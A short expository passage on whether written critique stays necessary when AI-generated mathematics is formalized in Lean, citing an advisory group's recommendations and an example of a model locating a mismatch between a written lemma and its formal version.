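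The opposing position is that written critique will remain necessary even if models learn to formalize everything. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the paper claims. Lean can't do this, nor can it find overclaims in an introduction, missing citations or errors in a written proof that differs from the formal one. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted before its October release recommends formal proofs whenever possible, but says that people still need to understand the results and check them collectively.

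Formal proof is a convincing way to establish whether a theorem is true, provided people can confirm that the formal statement matches the written one. This leaves them far less text to check, because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But critics are still needed, and formalization gives them the new task of finding mismatches between the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for differences between the written Lemma 8.6 and its Lean version. In under three and a half minutes, it found the extra derivative and located it in both texts. They had already told it which lemma to examine, so the example doesn't show that a model could find such a mismatch unaided in a long paper.
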